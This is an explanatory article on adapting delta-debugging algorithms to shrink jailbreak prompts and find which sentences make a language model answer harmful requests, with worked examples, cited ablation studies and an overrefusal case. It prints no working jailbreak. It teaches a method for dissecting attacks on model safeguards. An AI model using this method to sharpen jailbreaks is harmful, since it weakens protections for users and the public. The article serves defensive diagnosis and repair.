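# Minimizing jailbreak prompts to find which elements cause safety failures

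## Jailbreaks and the idea of shrinking a failing input

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Many jailbreaks are long, and much of their text may have nothing to do with why they work. Prompt minimization automatically deletes pieces of such a prompt, keeping each deletion only if the rest still works, until no remaining piece can be removed. The technique comes from software engineering, where programmers have long used it to find which part of a large file makes a program crash. Developers can use it to find which few sentences got past a model's safety training, which gives them a starting point for repairing it.

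### Prompts, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text it receives is the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is hidden from the user, followed by the user's message. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. To produce each token of the reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and the software draws one. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending models against one class of jailbreaks, writes this as $R \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid P)$, where the response $R$ is a random sample from a distribution that depends on the prompt $P$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

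A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet will continue a harmful request much as it continues a harmless one, so developers add safety training. One common form uses human ratings of responses to steer the model away from unsafe ones. Another has the model criticize and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. Many developers also add filters that block harmful text going into or coming out of the finished model. These measures are meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, meaning that it declines to help. They sometimes also cause overrefusal, the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process running in the background and is refused, presumably because of the word "kill".

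Jailbreaks are the opposite failure. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the model's input as a safe system prompt joined to a user prompt, which the attacker must write so that it overrides the system prompt. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) summarizes the explanation Wei and colleagues gave in 2023 for why jailbreaks are possible. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model understands, so the model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse anything like it.

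Developers have made uneven progress against jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found universal jailbreaks for two of the flagship models they examined, but none for the latest Claude and GPT models.

### What a working jailbreak leaves unknown

Suppose a prompt consists of a harmful request and six components around it, numbered 1 to 6, where a component is any unit that can be deleted, such as a sentence, a word, or an instruction to play a role. The model refuses the bare request and answers the full prompt. These two results don't show whether component 4 contributed to the failure.

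The tester still knows almost nothing about which components matter, because six components can be present or absent in $2^6 = 64$ combinations and the tester has seen only two. Component 4 may cause the failure on its own, it may work only together with component 1, or it may be padding that the prompt's author copied from somewhere else. It may even make the jailbreak less effective. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025) measured such a case when it tested a jailbreak of several components on several commercial models and then removed components one at a time. Removing one component markedly lowered the share of successful attempts on every model, while removing another made little difference. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, removing a third raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points in Chinese and 3 in English.

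Careful reading does not reveal which part of a jailbreak prompt caused the failure, because nearly any sentence in it could plausibly be blamed. An investigator also cannot trace the execution line by line, as a programmer would with ordinary software. *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with non-adversarial prompts in business software, where the model exposes no execution path and the prompts have grown too long to inspect by hand. The investigator therefore has to experiment by changing the prompt and observing how the model responds.

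### How programmers shrink a crash

Programmers had the same trouble with long inputs well before language models. In July 1999, the open-source web browser Mozilla had more than 370 open bug reports that still needed simplifying, and its engineers were offering T-shirts to volunteers who would help. Simplifying a report meant taking a page that crashed the browser and removing everything that wasn't needed to cause the crash.

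Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, used a program to shrink failing inputs automatically. In one case, a user had reported that his browser crashed when he printed a certain web page. His instructions for reproducing the crash were to print to a file, set the bottom and right margins to .50, then do it all again. Hildebrandt and Zeller recorded 95 user actions (key presses, mouse movements, clicks), and their program repeatedly deleted some, replayed the rest and checked for a crash. After 82 runs, the margin settings had proved irrelevant and only three actions were left: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it.

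They then turned to the page itself, which was 896 lines long, or 39,094 characters. After 57 runs their program had reduced it to one line, the code for a selection list. Some further trimming by hand left this:

`<SELECT>`

Printing a page that contained only that tag crashed the browser. The two reductions took 35 minutes in total on a PC of the time.

The procedure needs a failing input, a reducer and a failure test. The reducer is a program that proposes smaller versions of the input. The failure test, which compiler engineers call an interestingness test, automatically checks whether each version still causes the unwanted behavior. If it does, the reducer keeps the smaller version and continues cutting from there. If not, the reducer puts the piece back and tries removing another.

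A reducer can work without any information about what causes a failure. The blog post *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* builds one in under twenty lines of Python that just deletes a line at a time. The post tries it on a toy program that prints a warning when it meets a word of more than 25 letters. Starting from a computer's whole dictionary file, the reducer cut the input down to "antidisestablishmentarianism". Nothing in the reducer refers to word length. It only checks whether the warning persists after each deletion, so the same few lines work on any text file and any program. According to the post, better reducers commonly achieve reductions of 95 to 99%.

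A short failing input is easier to think about and to report. *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook The Fuzzing Book, adds that shrinking inputs also reveals duplicates. Twenty bug reports that look unrelated may all shrink to the same few characters, in which case one fix resolves them all. In one of the chapter's examples, the expression `1 + 2 * 3 / 0` makes Python stop with a division-by-zero error, and a reducer cuts it to `3/0`. The slash and the zero cause the error, while the 3 remains only because a division needs a number to divide, and any other number would have worked. So even in a simple case, the reduced input contains both the cause of the failure and whatever else is needed to trigger it.

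### From the crash to the jailbreak

Most of this carries over to jailbreaks. The program under test becomes the target model, the language model whose failure the investigator wants to understand. The input becomes the jailbreak prompt, cut into components. The reducer hardly needs to change, since it doesn't depend on what the input contains. It only needs to send prompts and read replies, so a developer's outside testers can use it over the internet without access to the model's internals.

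The failure test takes more thought for a jailbreak than for a browser crash, which the operating system reports unambiguously. The test has to send the shortened prompt to the target model, collect the reply, and give it to a judge, a second model or a classifier that labels the reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or something else. The words "pass" and "fail" are also ambiguous. In Zhou and colleagues' work on overrefusal, a refusal counts as a "FAIL" because the refusal is the bug, whereas in papers on jailbreaks an attack fails when the model refuses. It is safer to say that a prompt *reproduces the failure* under study.

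The deeper difference is that a crash needs no particular content, whereas a jailbreak needs a harmful request. Mozilla's bug-search page could be reduced to a single tag, with no search form left, and still be a useful test case because it crashed the browser. A reducer working on a jailbreak will eventually try deleting the harmful request. What remains might be some harmless role-play, which the model will answer without refusing, as it should. If the failure test checks only that the model did not refuse, it will accept this version and keep accepting shorter ones, very likely down to a blank prompt.

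Programmers know this problem well. The popular reducer Shrink Ray checks at the outset whether the failure test would accept an empty file, and *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes setting off that check "worryingly often". With a crash, the problem is a mistake in writing the test, but with a jailbreak it follows from the definition of the failure, because a jailbreak has occurred only if the harmful request is still in the prompt and the model has still answered it.

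The basic rule is therefore to hold the request fixed and reduce only the text around it. Let $Q$ be the request and $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$ the components that surround it. The reducer chooses a subset $S \subseteq C$, and the target model receives $Q$ together with the components in $S$ and returns a response $R$. The failure test must take both $Q$ and $R$ into account. *Snare* defines such a test for prompts that consist of a harmful question followed by a string. Its indicator $\mathcal{I}(Q, R)$ equals 1 if $R$ is a successful jailbreak *for the question* $Q$, and 0 otherwise. The same definition works when the extra text comes before the request or on both sides of it.

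Fixing the request also gives the reduction a sensible starting point. Hildebrandt and Zeller require that the full input produces the failure and that the smallest possible input does not. For a browser, the smallest input is an empty page. For a jailbreak, it is the bare request, with $S = \varnothing$, which the model must refuse. This is worth checking every time, because if the model answers the plain request anyway, the six components around it did not cause the failure. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for explanations inside the model and does not edit the text, applies the same filter by considering only pairs in which the original harmful prompt failed and its jailbreak version succeeded.

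A prompt counts as "still answered" only if the model provides some of what the request asked for. A reply can fail this condition without being a refusal, by changing the subject or by being too general to be useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared automatic judges and found that difficult replies of this kind remain much harder to classify than the rest. If a judge mistakes one for an answer, it counts a failed attack as a success. In a survey of many prompts, this error inflates the success rate. It is arguably worse in a reduction, because the reducer keeps the shortened prompt and makes all its later cuts from there.

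The rule is harder to apply when the jailbreak disguises the request itself. If the request is encoded, the prompt contains no plain $Q$ with removable text around it, and deletion cannot undo the encoding. Holding the request fixed then has to mean holding its meaning fixed.

### How much of this anyone has done

The standard reduction method is delta debugging, a family of algorithms that includes Hildebrandt and Zeller's ddmin. Engineers have used it widely, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists applications to XML documents, traffic between web services, logical formulas and test scenarios for software-controlled machines.

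Researchers have recently applied this technique to prompts too. Zhou and colleagues ran it on prompts that models had refused, and Zhu and colleagues, at Amazon, ran it on prompts that gave wrong answers in business software. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) used it to reduce the number of worked examples in ordinary prompts. An open-source tool, promptmin, shrinks any prompt for which the user can supply a failure test.

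No study published by December 2026 appears to have run delta debugging on successful jailbreaks from start to finish, with the request held fixed and a judge checking each shortened prompt, even though all the necessary parts are available. A reduction step inside a tool for generating jailbreaks would be easy to miss, however. Among the nearest work, *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) pruned machine-generated attack strings using the model's internals and found that most of the tokens mattered. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests on seven models, for 35,000 attempts, and looked for features associated with success across all of them. That may show what tends to matter in jailbreaks, but not which sentences a particular jailbreak depends on.

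Experiments like the one in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* are the closest in spirit to reduction. They remove one component at a time from the full prompt, which researchers call ablation. Ablation is informative and takes little compute, but it can miss components that substitute for each other. Suppose components 2 and 5 do the same job, so that either suffices. The jailbreak still works when only one of them is removed, so ablation marks both as useless, even though the model would refuse a prompt without either. A reducer leaves component 2 out and continues from the shorter prompt. Removing component 5 then makes the jailbreak fail, so the reducer keeps it.

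## How delta debugging finds a minimal failing input

Deleting one component at a time works well on a prompt of six components, but on a web page of 896 lines it takes at least 896 browser launches, nearly all of them to remove a single irrelevant line. Delta debugging tries big cuts first and turns to smaller ones only when the big cuts make the failure disappear. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) set out the standard version, ddmin, in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* and proved what it guarantees and how many tests it can take.

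### The algorithm

Let the input be a set of components $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$. A candidate is any subset $S \subseteq C$, with its components in their original order. For a jailbreak, every candidate also contains the fixed request. The failure test $T(S)$ returns 1 if the candidate reproduces the failure, 0 if it does not, and "?" if the test is unresolved.

Unresolved tests are common when the input must follow a grammar. Half of a C program is usually not a valid C program, so the compiler rejects it before reaching the code that crashes. With a language model, a test might be unresolved because the reply broke off early or because the judge could not label it. ddmin treats "?" like 0, since it keeps a smaller candidate only if that candidate definitely reproduces the failure.

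The algorithm requires $T(\varnothing) = 0$ and $T(C) = 1$. It splits the current set $S$, at first the whole of $C$, into $k$ chunks $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$ of roughly equal size, starting with $k = 2$. Then it goes through these steps:

1. Test each chunk alone. If one reproduces the failure, discard everything else and start again on that chunk with $k = 2$.
2. Otherwise, test each complement $S \setminus \Delta_i$, which is everything except one chunk. If one reproduces the failure, drop the missing chunk for good and continue with $k - 1$ chunks.
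3. Otherwise, double the number of chunks, up to one chunk per component, and return to step 1.
4. If every chunk is already a single component, stop and return $S$.

In Zeller and Hildebrandt's recursive form, with slightly different symbols, this is

$$
\mathrm{ddmin}(S, k) =
\begin{cases}
\mathrm{ddmin}(\Delta_i, 2) & \text{if } T(\Delta_i) = 1 \text{ for some } i \\
\mathrm{ddmin}(S \setminus \Delta_i, \max(k-1, 2)) & \text{else if } T(S \setminus \Delta_i) = 1 \text{ for some } i \\
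\mathrm{ddmin}(S, \min(2k, |S|)) & \text{else if } k < |S| \\
S & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Keeping only one chunk rarely preserves a failure that needs several components, but when it does, one test shrinks the input by half or more. Removing one chunk is more likely to preserve the failure but shrinks the input more slowly. Smaller chunks are even more likely to be removable but require more tests.

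The number of chunks falls by only one after a successful removal, so that the chunks stay the same size. A reducer that has just removed one chunk out of 32 goes on to try the other 31. If it restarted with halves, it would have to work through 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks before it got back to chunks this small.

### Eight sentences, two of which matter

Suppose eight numbered sentences surround a fixed request, and the model answers it exactly when sentences 3 and 6 are both present. Suppose the model also behaves the same way every time, which real models do not. The table lists every candidate that ddmin tests, with a dot for each deleted sentence.

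| Test | Sentences kept | Failure reproduced? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 · · · · | no | |
| 2 | · · · · 5 6 7 8 | no | Neither half works, so split into quarters |
| 3 | 1 2 · · · · · · | no | |
| 4 | · · 3 4 · · · · | no | |
| 5 | · · · · 5 6 · · | no | |
| 6 | · · · · · · 7 8 | no | No quarter works alone, so try removing quarters |
| 7 | · · 3 4 5 6 7 8 | yes | Drop 1 and 2 |
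| 8 | · · 3 4 · · 7 8 | no | |
| 9 | · · 3 4 5 6 · · | yes | Drop 7 and 8, then split into single sentences |
| 10 | · · 3 · · · · · | no | |
| 11 | · · · 4 · · · · | no | |
| 12 | · · · · 5 · · · | no | |
| 13 | · · · · · 6 · · | no | No sentence works alone, so try removing single sentences |
| 14 | · · · 4 5 6 · · | no | |
| 15 | · · 3 · 5 6 · · | yes | Drop 4 |
| 16 | · · 3 · · 6 · · | yes | Drop 5 |

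After test 16, only sentences 3 and 6 are left. Neither triggered the failure alone in tests 10 and 13, so ddmin stops. It has run 16 tests, or 18 with the initial checks of the bare request and the full prompt.

The count is this low because the reducer caches its results, and twelve of the candidates it generates in this run are repeats. Right after test 7, for instance, removing sentences 3 and 4 would leave 5 to 8, which it already tested in test 2.

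Sixteen tests is still a lot for eight sentences. Deleting them one at a time from the front takes eight tests, plus two more to confirm that neither remaining sentence can be removed. Much of the difference comes from step 1, which took up tests 3 to 6 and 10 to 13 without a single success. The implementation in The Fuzzing Book omits step 1 and only removes chunks, so it would need 12 tests here. Removing large chunks is more useful on long inputs, where large stretches are irrelevant and one test can remove hundreds of components.

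### What "minimal" means

A result $S$ of ddmin is 1-minimal. That means $S$ reproduces the failure and stops doing so if any single component is removed:

$$T(S) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(S \setminus \{c_i\}) \neq 1 \ \text{ for every } c_i \in S.$$

The final $S$ satisfies the definition because ddmin stops only when its chunks are single components and it has tried removing each of them from $S$ without success.

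A globally smallest input meets a much stronger condition, which is that no subset of $C$ with fewer components reproduces the failure. A tester who knows nothing about the program except its test results may have to try every subset other than the empty and the full one to establish this, or $2^n - 2$ subsets. That is 254 tests for eight sentences, and a 270-digit number of tests for 896 lines. Even checking that no combination of components can be removed from a finished result $S$ without losing the failure takes up to $2^{|S|} - 2$ tests, so Zeller and Hildebrandt require only that no single component can be removed.

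A quiz in the University of Washington's lecture slides *Delta Debugging* (2021) shows how much the two notions can differ. A program crashes when its input contains an even number of a's and an odd number of b's. The string "aab" is 1-minimal, because removing either a leaves an odd number of a's and removing the b leaves no b's. But "b" alone also crashes the program, since zero is even. A reducer that only removes chunks stops at "aab". The full ddmin finds "b" because step 1 also tests each letter alone, so that step is not always wasted.

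ddmin can get stuck too. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2021), give an eight-line Python program in which any valid call to the function `type()` is supposed to trigger an error. Line 3 sets a variable `b` to 1.0, lines 4 to 7 compute a different value for `b`, and line 8 calls `type(b)`. Lines 3 and 8 would be enough. ddmin runs 28 tests, removes line 3, and returns the other seven lines. To find the two-line version it would have had to remove lines 4 to 7 together, and that block straddles the boundaries at which ddmin cuts. The seven lines are still 1-minimal.

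The same could easily happen with a jailbreak. If a prompt contains a short set of sentences and a longer set that can each cause the failure, an early deletion may remove part of the short set, and the reducer will then shrink the longer one. So a 1-minimal prompt of seven sentences is no evidence that the failure requires seven sentences.

### How many tests it takes

In the best case, a single component causes the failure, and every candidate that contains it reproduces the failure. One of the two halves then reproduces the failure at each step, so ddmin becomes a binary search with at most $2 \log_2 n$ tests.

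The worst case has two phases. First, no reduction succeeds until the chunks are single components, which takes $2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 2n = 4n$ tests. Then only the last removal in each round succeeds, which takes another $2(n-1) + 2(n-2) + \dots + 2 = n^2 - n$. The total is $n^2 + 3n$. For a prompt of 40 sentences, the bounds are 10 tests in the best case and 1,720 in the worst. The Fuzzing Book calls the worst case "pretty pathological", and only an odd failure produces it. But when each test needs a model's reply and a judge's verdict, perhaps several times because replies vary, even a few hundred tests are expensive.

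The Mozilla crash falls between these bounds. Reducing the 95 user actions took 82 tests, hardly fewer than trying each action once, but reducing the 896 lines of the web page took only 57. The remaining line was a 40-character tag, and for the 2002 paper ddmin also did the final trimming, character by character, in another 26 tests. The original page contained several selection lists, and the reduction returned just one of them. Zeller and Hildebrandt accept this because they think a programmer should fix the first failure before looking for others like it.

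In their other cases, ddmin used most of its tests on the later, smaller reductions. A 755-character C program crashed the GCC compiler. Two tests cut it to 188 characters, but ddmin needed 731 more to reach 77, because nearly every deletion inside a small program breaks its syntax. In another experiment, they crashed flex, a tool for generating text scanners, by feeding it a million random characters. After 494 tests the input was down to 2,122 characters. Removing the last removable character took over 10,000 more tests.

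Most of the tests in the flex case were therefore due to the size of the reduced input. To confirm that a result is 1-minimal, a reducer has to test removing each remaining component, so a failure that depends on forty sentences takes more tests to isolate than one that depends on two. Zeller and Hildebrandt suggest stopping at a time limit or once the input is small enough. That seems sensible for a prompt, provided the tester doesn't then describe the result as minimal.

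When an input must follow a grammar, ddmin may be unable to shrink it at all. The Fuzzing Book runs ddmin on the expression `1 + (2 * 3)` with a program that accepts only valid arithmetic and fails on parentheses. All 20 candidates are invalid, so ddmin returns the expression unchanged. Reducers that use the input's structure avoid this problem. Ordinary prose is less prone to it, because a language model will respond to almost any text.

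### Isolating one difference

Zeller and Hildebrandt's second algorithm, dd, solves a narrower problem than ddmin with far fewer tests. ddmin shrinks the failing input and makes little use of candidates that do not reproduce the failure. dd shrinks an input that reproduces the failure and also grows a subset of it that does not. It stops when the difference between the two inputs is 1-minimal, which in the simplest case means a single component.

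For a jailbreak, the search starts with the bare request, which the model refuses, and the full prompt, which it answers. With the eight sentences it could go like this:

- Sentences 1 to 4 get a refusal, so they become the new refused version. The difference is now 5 to 8.
- Sentences 1 to 6 get an answer, so they become the new answered version. The difference is now 5 and 6.
- Sentences 1 to 5 get a refusal. The difference is sentence 6.

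That took three tests, and the general bound is $\log_2 n$ tests when no test is unresolved. The tester now has two prompts that make the same request and differ in one sentence, and the model refused one and answered the other. This comparison is strong evidence that sentence 6 matters *in that context*.

It leaves out sentence 3, which is in both prompts. If the search had started from the second half, it would have ended after three tests with sentence 3 as the difference and sentence 6 in the shared text. A developer who saw only one of these results might train the model against one sentence without knowing that the failure requires both. Zeller and Hildebrandt acknowledge that the programmer has to keep the common context in mind, and that this context can be long.

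dd can need far fewer tests than ddmin, though. On the 40-character tag from the Mozilla page, dd needed seven tests where ddmin needed 26, and the difference it found was the opening `<`, without which the browser treats the tag as plain text. On the GCC program, dd took 59 tests to find a two-character difference in an assignment inside a loop. On the million-character flex input, with a stricter test that also required the crash to occur at the same place, dd needed 33 tests and ddmin 37,454.

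Unresolved tests matter more in dd than in ddmin. If a judge labels a garbled reply as a refusal, dd will adopt that prompt as its refused version, and the final pair will show the difference between an answer and a garbled reply. To prevent this, the tester has to mark such replies "?", which leaves both of dd's current prompts unchanged but requires extra tests.

### Choosing deletions by probability

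ddmin follows a fixed schedule. In the Python example it tried to remove line 8, the one line that no version could do without, 13 times. Wang and colleagues designed probabilistic delta debugging, or ProbDD, to learn from such failures.

ProbDD gives each component a probability $p_i$ of belonging to the set that the failure needs. All components start with the same value. If the components are independent, deleting a set $D$ preserves the failure with probability $\prod_{i \in D}(1 - p_i)$, so the expected number of components removed is

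$$|D| \prod_{i \in D} (1 - p_i).$$

A larger $D$ would remove more but is less likely to work. ProbDD sorts the components by probability and adds them to $D$, lowest first, until this expected gain starts to fall. Then it tests the deletion. If the failure persists, the deleted components are gone and their probabilities become 0. If the failure disappears, at least one component in $D$ was needed, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of each:

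$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i}{1 - \prod_{j \in D}(1 - p_j)}.$$

When $D$ holds a single component, the new value is exactly 1, and ProbDD never tries to delete that component again. It stops when every probability is 0 or 1.

In the same eight-sentence example, every $p_i$ starts at 0.25 and ties are broken in order. Deleting three or four sentences has the highest expected gain, about 1.27. If ProbDD tries four, deleting sentences 1 to 4 fails and so does deleting 5 to 8, which raises all eight probabilities to 0.37. Deleting two at a time is now best. ProbDD deletes sentences 1 and 2, fails to delete 3 and 4 together or 5 and 6 together, and then deletes 7 and 8. The four remaining sentences are now at 0.61, so deleting one at a time is best. ProbDD deletes 4 and 5, while 3 and 6 reach probability 1. This takes nine different tests, compared with 16 for ddmin.

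Wang and colleagues replaced ddmin with ProbDD in two existing reducers, one for tree-structured files and one for C programs, and ran them on 40 inputs with a limit of three hours each. ProbDD's results were on average 59% smaller than ddmin's for trees and 12% smaller for C programs. Where both versions finished in time, ProbDD took 63% less time for trees and 45% less for C programs. Its worst case grows in proportion to $n$, compared with $n^2$ for ddmin. ProbDD did worse in two of the 60 comparisons, both times because the needed components were next to each other, which violates its assumption that components are independent. Sentences in a jailbreak probably violate that assumption fairly often, since an instruction and the example that follows it tend to work together.

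The probabilities themselves contribute little. *Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) found that they act as counters that go up each time a deletion fails. In the eight-sentence run, for example, a sentence with no failed deletions has probability 0.25 and is tested in a group of four. After one failure its probability is 0.37 and it is tested in a group of two, and after two failures its probability is 0.61 and it is tested alone. A simplified version with plain counters performed as well as ProbDD on 76 benchmarks, and choosing components at random made no significant difference to efficiency.

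According to the same analysis, the gains come from skipping two kinds of tests that rarely succeed. ddmin runs many tests that keep one small chunk and discard the rest, and many that try to delete chunks it has already failed to delete. In the table above, the small chunks account for eight of the 16 tests, and ProbDD ran only one of those eight.

ProbDD does not guarantee a 1-minimal result. It marked sentence 3 as essential while sentences 4 and 5 were still in the prompt, and it never tested sentence 6 alone. That is safe if the failure is monotonic, meaning that if an input reproduces it, every larger version does too. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) relies on the same property. It uses past results to estimate how far the property holds and skips candidates that are unlikely to reproduce the failure. If the failure is not monotonic,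 a deletion that failed early may succeed after other text is removed. A tester who wants a 1-minimal result from ProbDD can finish by trying to delete each remaining sentence on its own, repeating until a whole round removes nothing. This takes few tests when only two or three sentences are left.

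## Splitting a prompt into pieces and choosing what to delete or replace

The tester must decide how to cut an input into components, since neither ddmin nor ProbDD specifies this, and the choice limits what the reduction can find. If the components are paragraphs, a reducer may stop at a single paragraph of 150 words. The result is 1-minimal, but it shows only that the failure depends on something in that paragraph, which could be four words or all 150. MacIver's *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* makes the general point that developers can tell what is essential from the details left in a reduced input only if they know which details the reducer could have removed.

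Small components have a different drawback, which is easiest to see in an example.

### One refused request, cut two ways

Suppose a model refuses this harmless message from a programmer:

1. I look after a small web server.
2. One of its processes has stopped responding.
3. How do I kill the parent and all of its children?
4. A one-line command is enough.

In Unix, a process that starts other processes is their parent, the processes it starts are its children, and to kill a process is to end it. Suppose also that this model refuses every message that contains both "kill" and either "parent" or "children", and answers everything else. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but it makes the results easy to check.

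With sentences as components, ddmin needs three tests. The model answers sentences 1 and 2 together, refuses sentences 3 and 4 together, and refuses sentence 3 alone. The reducer returns sentence 3, which is readable, but the result doesn't show which of its eleven words matter.

With words as components, the reducer can continue from there. Working from the left, it drops "How", "do" and "I", has to keep "kill", and drops "the". It can also drop "parent", because "kill" and "children" are both still present. The reduced prompt is "kill children?"

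That is more precise, but it is no longer a question about software, so refusing it is not a mistake. Sentence 3 alone already has this problem, because the word "processes" was in sentence 2. The result also leaves out "parent", although "kill the parent" would have triggered a refusal just as well.

Real reductions leave similar fragments. In their study of overrefusal, Zhou and colleagues moved from sentences to words and ended up with "creating a duplicate ethical?" and "some questionable methods taxes?", among others. Someone who knows the original prompt can guess what these meant, but it is harder to tell whether the model refused the fragment for the same reason as the full prompt.

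Deleting words from a prompt may also change a model's behavior simply by making the prompt ungrammatical. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, removed words from benchmark questions and gave them to eight models. The mildest version, which removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other kinds of function words, lowered accuracy. It also made the prompts about 15 tokens shorter, yet replies from GPT-5.4 and two Claude models grew by 10 to 18 tokens on average, while GPT-4o's stayed the same length. Bad grammar is probably not the whole explanation, because removing prepositions also removes information, such as the difference between "before lunch" and "after lunch". The questions also had nothing to do with refusals. Still, a reducer that deletes words does much the same thing to a prompt, so the tester can't assume that the model will treat what remains as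 a shorter version of the original.

In an experiment on earlier language models, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed unimportant words one at a time for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Most of the shortened inputs made no sense to people, but the models kept giving their original answers, sometimes with more confidence. A tiny trigger may therefore reveal more about how a model handles nonsense than about the sentence it came from.

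Cutting by characters makes these problems worse. Deleting the first letter of "kill" leaves "ill", a different word with a different token. Character-level reduction makes sense for an input that crashes a parser, or perhaps for a machine-generated string with no grammar.

### Following the structure of the input

Compiler engineers faced a stricter version of the problem, since a compiler rejects a broken program. *HDD* (Misherghi and Su, 2006) solved much of it with hierarchical delta debugging, which first parses the input into a tree. In a C program, the top level contains whole functions and global declarations, the next contains statements, and the lower levels contain the expressions inside them. The reducer runs ddmin on the top level, discards the functions that aren't needed to reproduce the crash along with everything inside them, and then goes down a level. If the grammar requires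 a part that is irrelevant to the crash, the reducer replaces it with the smallest legal fragment. For example, a `while` loop must have a condition, so an irrelevant condition becomes `0`.

The hierarchical version took 86 tests on the GCC crash that Zeller and Hildebrandt had reduced, compared with 680 for ddmin, and the results were almost the same size. The difference was much larger on a 433-line XML file that crashed Mozilla. Character-level ddmin was far from finished after a day. Line-level ddmin took 1,092 tests and left 92 lines, while the hierarchical version took fewer than 130 tests and left 8 lines.

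Those 92 lines were 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any single line stopped the file from reproducing the crash. Many were pairs of opening and closing tags that had nothing to do with the crash, but deleting only one tag made the file unreadable. The reducer could remove a pair only if one component contained both tags.

For a prompt, the tree could run from sections to paragraphs, sentences, clauses and words. Some parts of a prompt depend on each other, such as the sentence "Follow the rules below" and the list of rules after it. If the reducer deletes the list but keeps the sentence, the model may respond only that the rules are missing, and the failure disappears just because the prompt is incomplete. If the two form one branch of the tree, the reducer can remove them together, or keep the branch and delete individual rules. No parser will build this tree automatically, because the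 links depend on meaning, so the tester has to mark them or use a language model to do it. The tree doesn't help when a prompt is a flat series of sentences, because with only one level the method is the same as plain ddmin.

One pass down the tree can also leave removable text behind. In another of Misherghi and Su's C programs, the first pass stopped at 57 tokens because variable declarations sat higher in the tree than the expressions that used them. The reducer had already moved past the declarations by the time it deleted those expressions. Repeating the procedure until nothing changed cut the program to 19 tokens. A prompt that introduces a character in its first paragraph and uses the name in its fifth would need a second pass for the same reason.

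### Rewriting as well as deleting

Even with the right tree, a reducer can't delete some text until it changes something else. C-Reduce, a reducer for C programs, therefore edits code as well as deleting it. It can replace `a+b` with `a`, remove a parameter from a function and from every call to it, or copy a short function's body into the place that calls it. It cycles through dozens of such edits until none makes further progress.

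*Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared C-Reduce with a widely used reducer that deletes lines. On 41 programs for which a compiler produced wrong code, the average size fell from 58,208 bytes to 7,256 with line deletion and to 258 with C-Reduce. On 57 programs that crashed a compiler, the average fell from 108,608 bytes to 10,407 with line deletion and to 151 with C-Reduce, which is short enough for a programmer to read at a glance.

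Some of the edits make the file longer. Regehr explains in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that these edits break links between parts of the program so that later edits can delete more. This also works on the programmer's message. Adding one word to sentence 3 gives "How do I kill the parent process and all of its children?" That sentence is harmless on its own, so the reducer can delete sentence 2 without turning the message into something a model ought to refuse. More generally, a prompt reducer could replace "it" or "the rules above" with what they refer to. It could also cut "polite and formal" to "formal", or a list of ten examples to one.

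Rewriting gives the reducer more ways to go wrong. Some C programs have undefined behavior, meaning the language standard lets the compiler do anything with them, so a strange result is not a bug. When Regehr and colleagues reduced the 41 wrong-code programs without their two strictest checkers, 12 of the reduced programs had undefined behavior and were useless as bug reports. "Kill children?" is useless for the same reason, because the model still refuses it but the refusal is no longer an error. When reducing an overrefusal, the reducer must therefore also check that each candidate is still harmless.

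It is unclear how much of C-Reduce's success would carry over to prose. Regehr found that the tool also works well on Java, Rust, Python and several other languages, apparently because they share structural features with C, but very poorly on PDF and JPEG files. Prose has few brackets or other delimiters to guide the edits. Regehr leaves open whether a reducer with no knowledge of the format could ever do as well.

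### Reducing the choices behind a prompt

If a program generated the input, the tester can reduce the program's choices instead of editing its output directly. Hypothesis, a Python library that tests software on random inputs, does this. Its generators build each input from a series of random choices, which Hypothesis records as a string of bits. To reduce a failing input, Hypothesis shortens or simplifies that string and runs the generator again. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, point out that the generator could have produced every reduced input by chance. If the generator makes only valid inputs, every reduced input is therefore valid too.

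Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction*, give an example of shrinking an input by removing steps from the process that generated it. A sign-up form asks for the same password twice and has a bug that appears when a valid password contains a "c". The failing input is "abc" on one line and "abc" on the next. Deleting any one stretch of text makes the two passwords differ or removes one of them, so the form rejects the input before reaching the bug. But the generator built the password one letter at a time and then copied it, so removing the steps that added "a" and "b" leaves "c" on both lines, which is valid and still triggers the bug.

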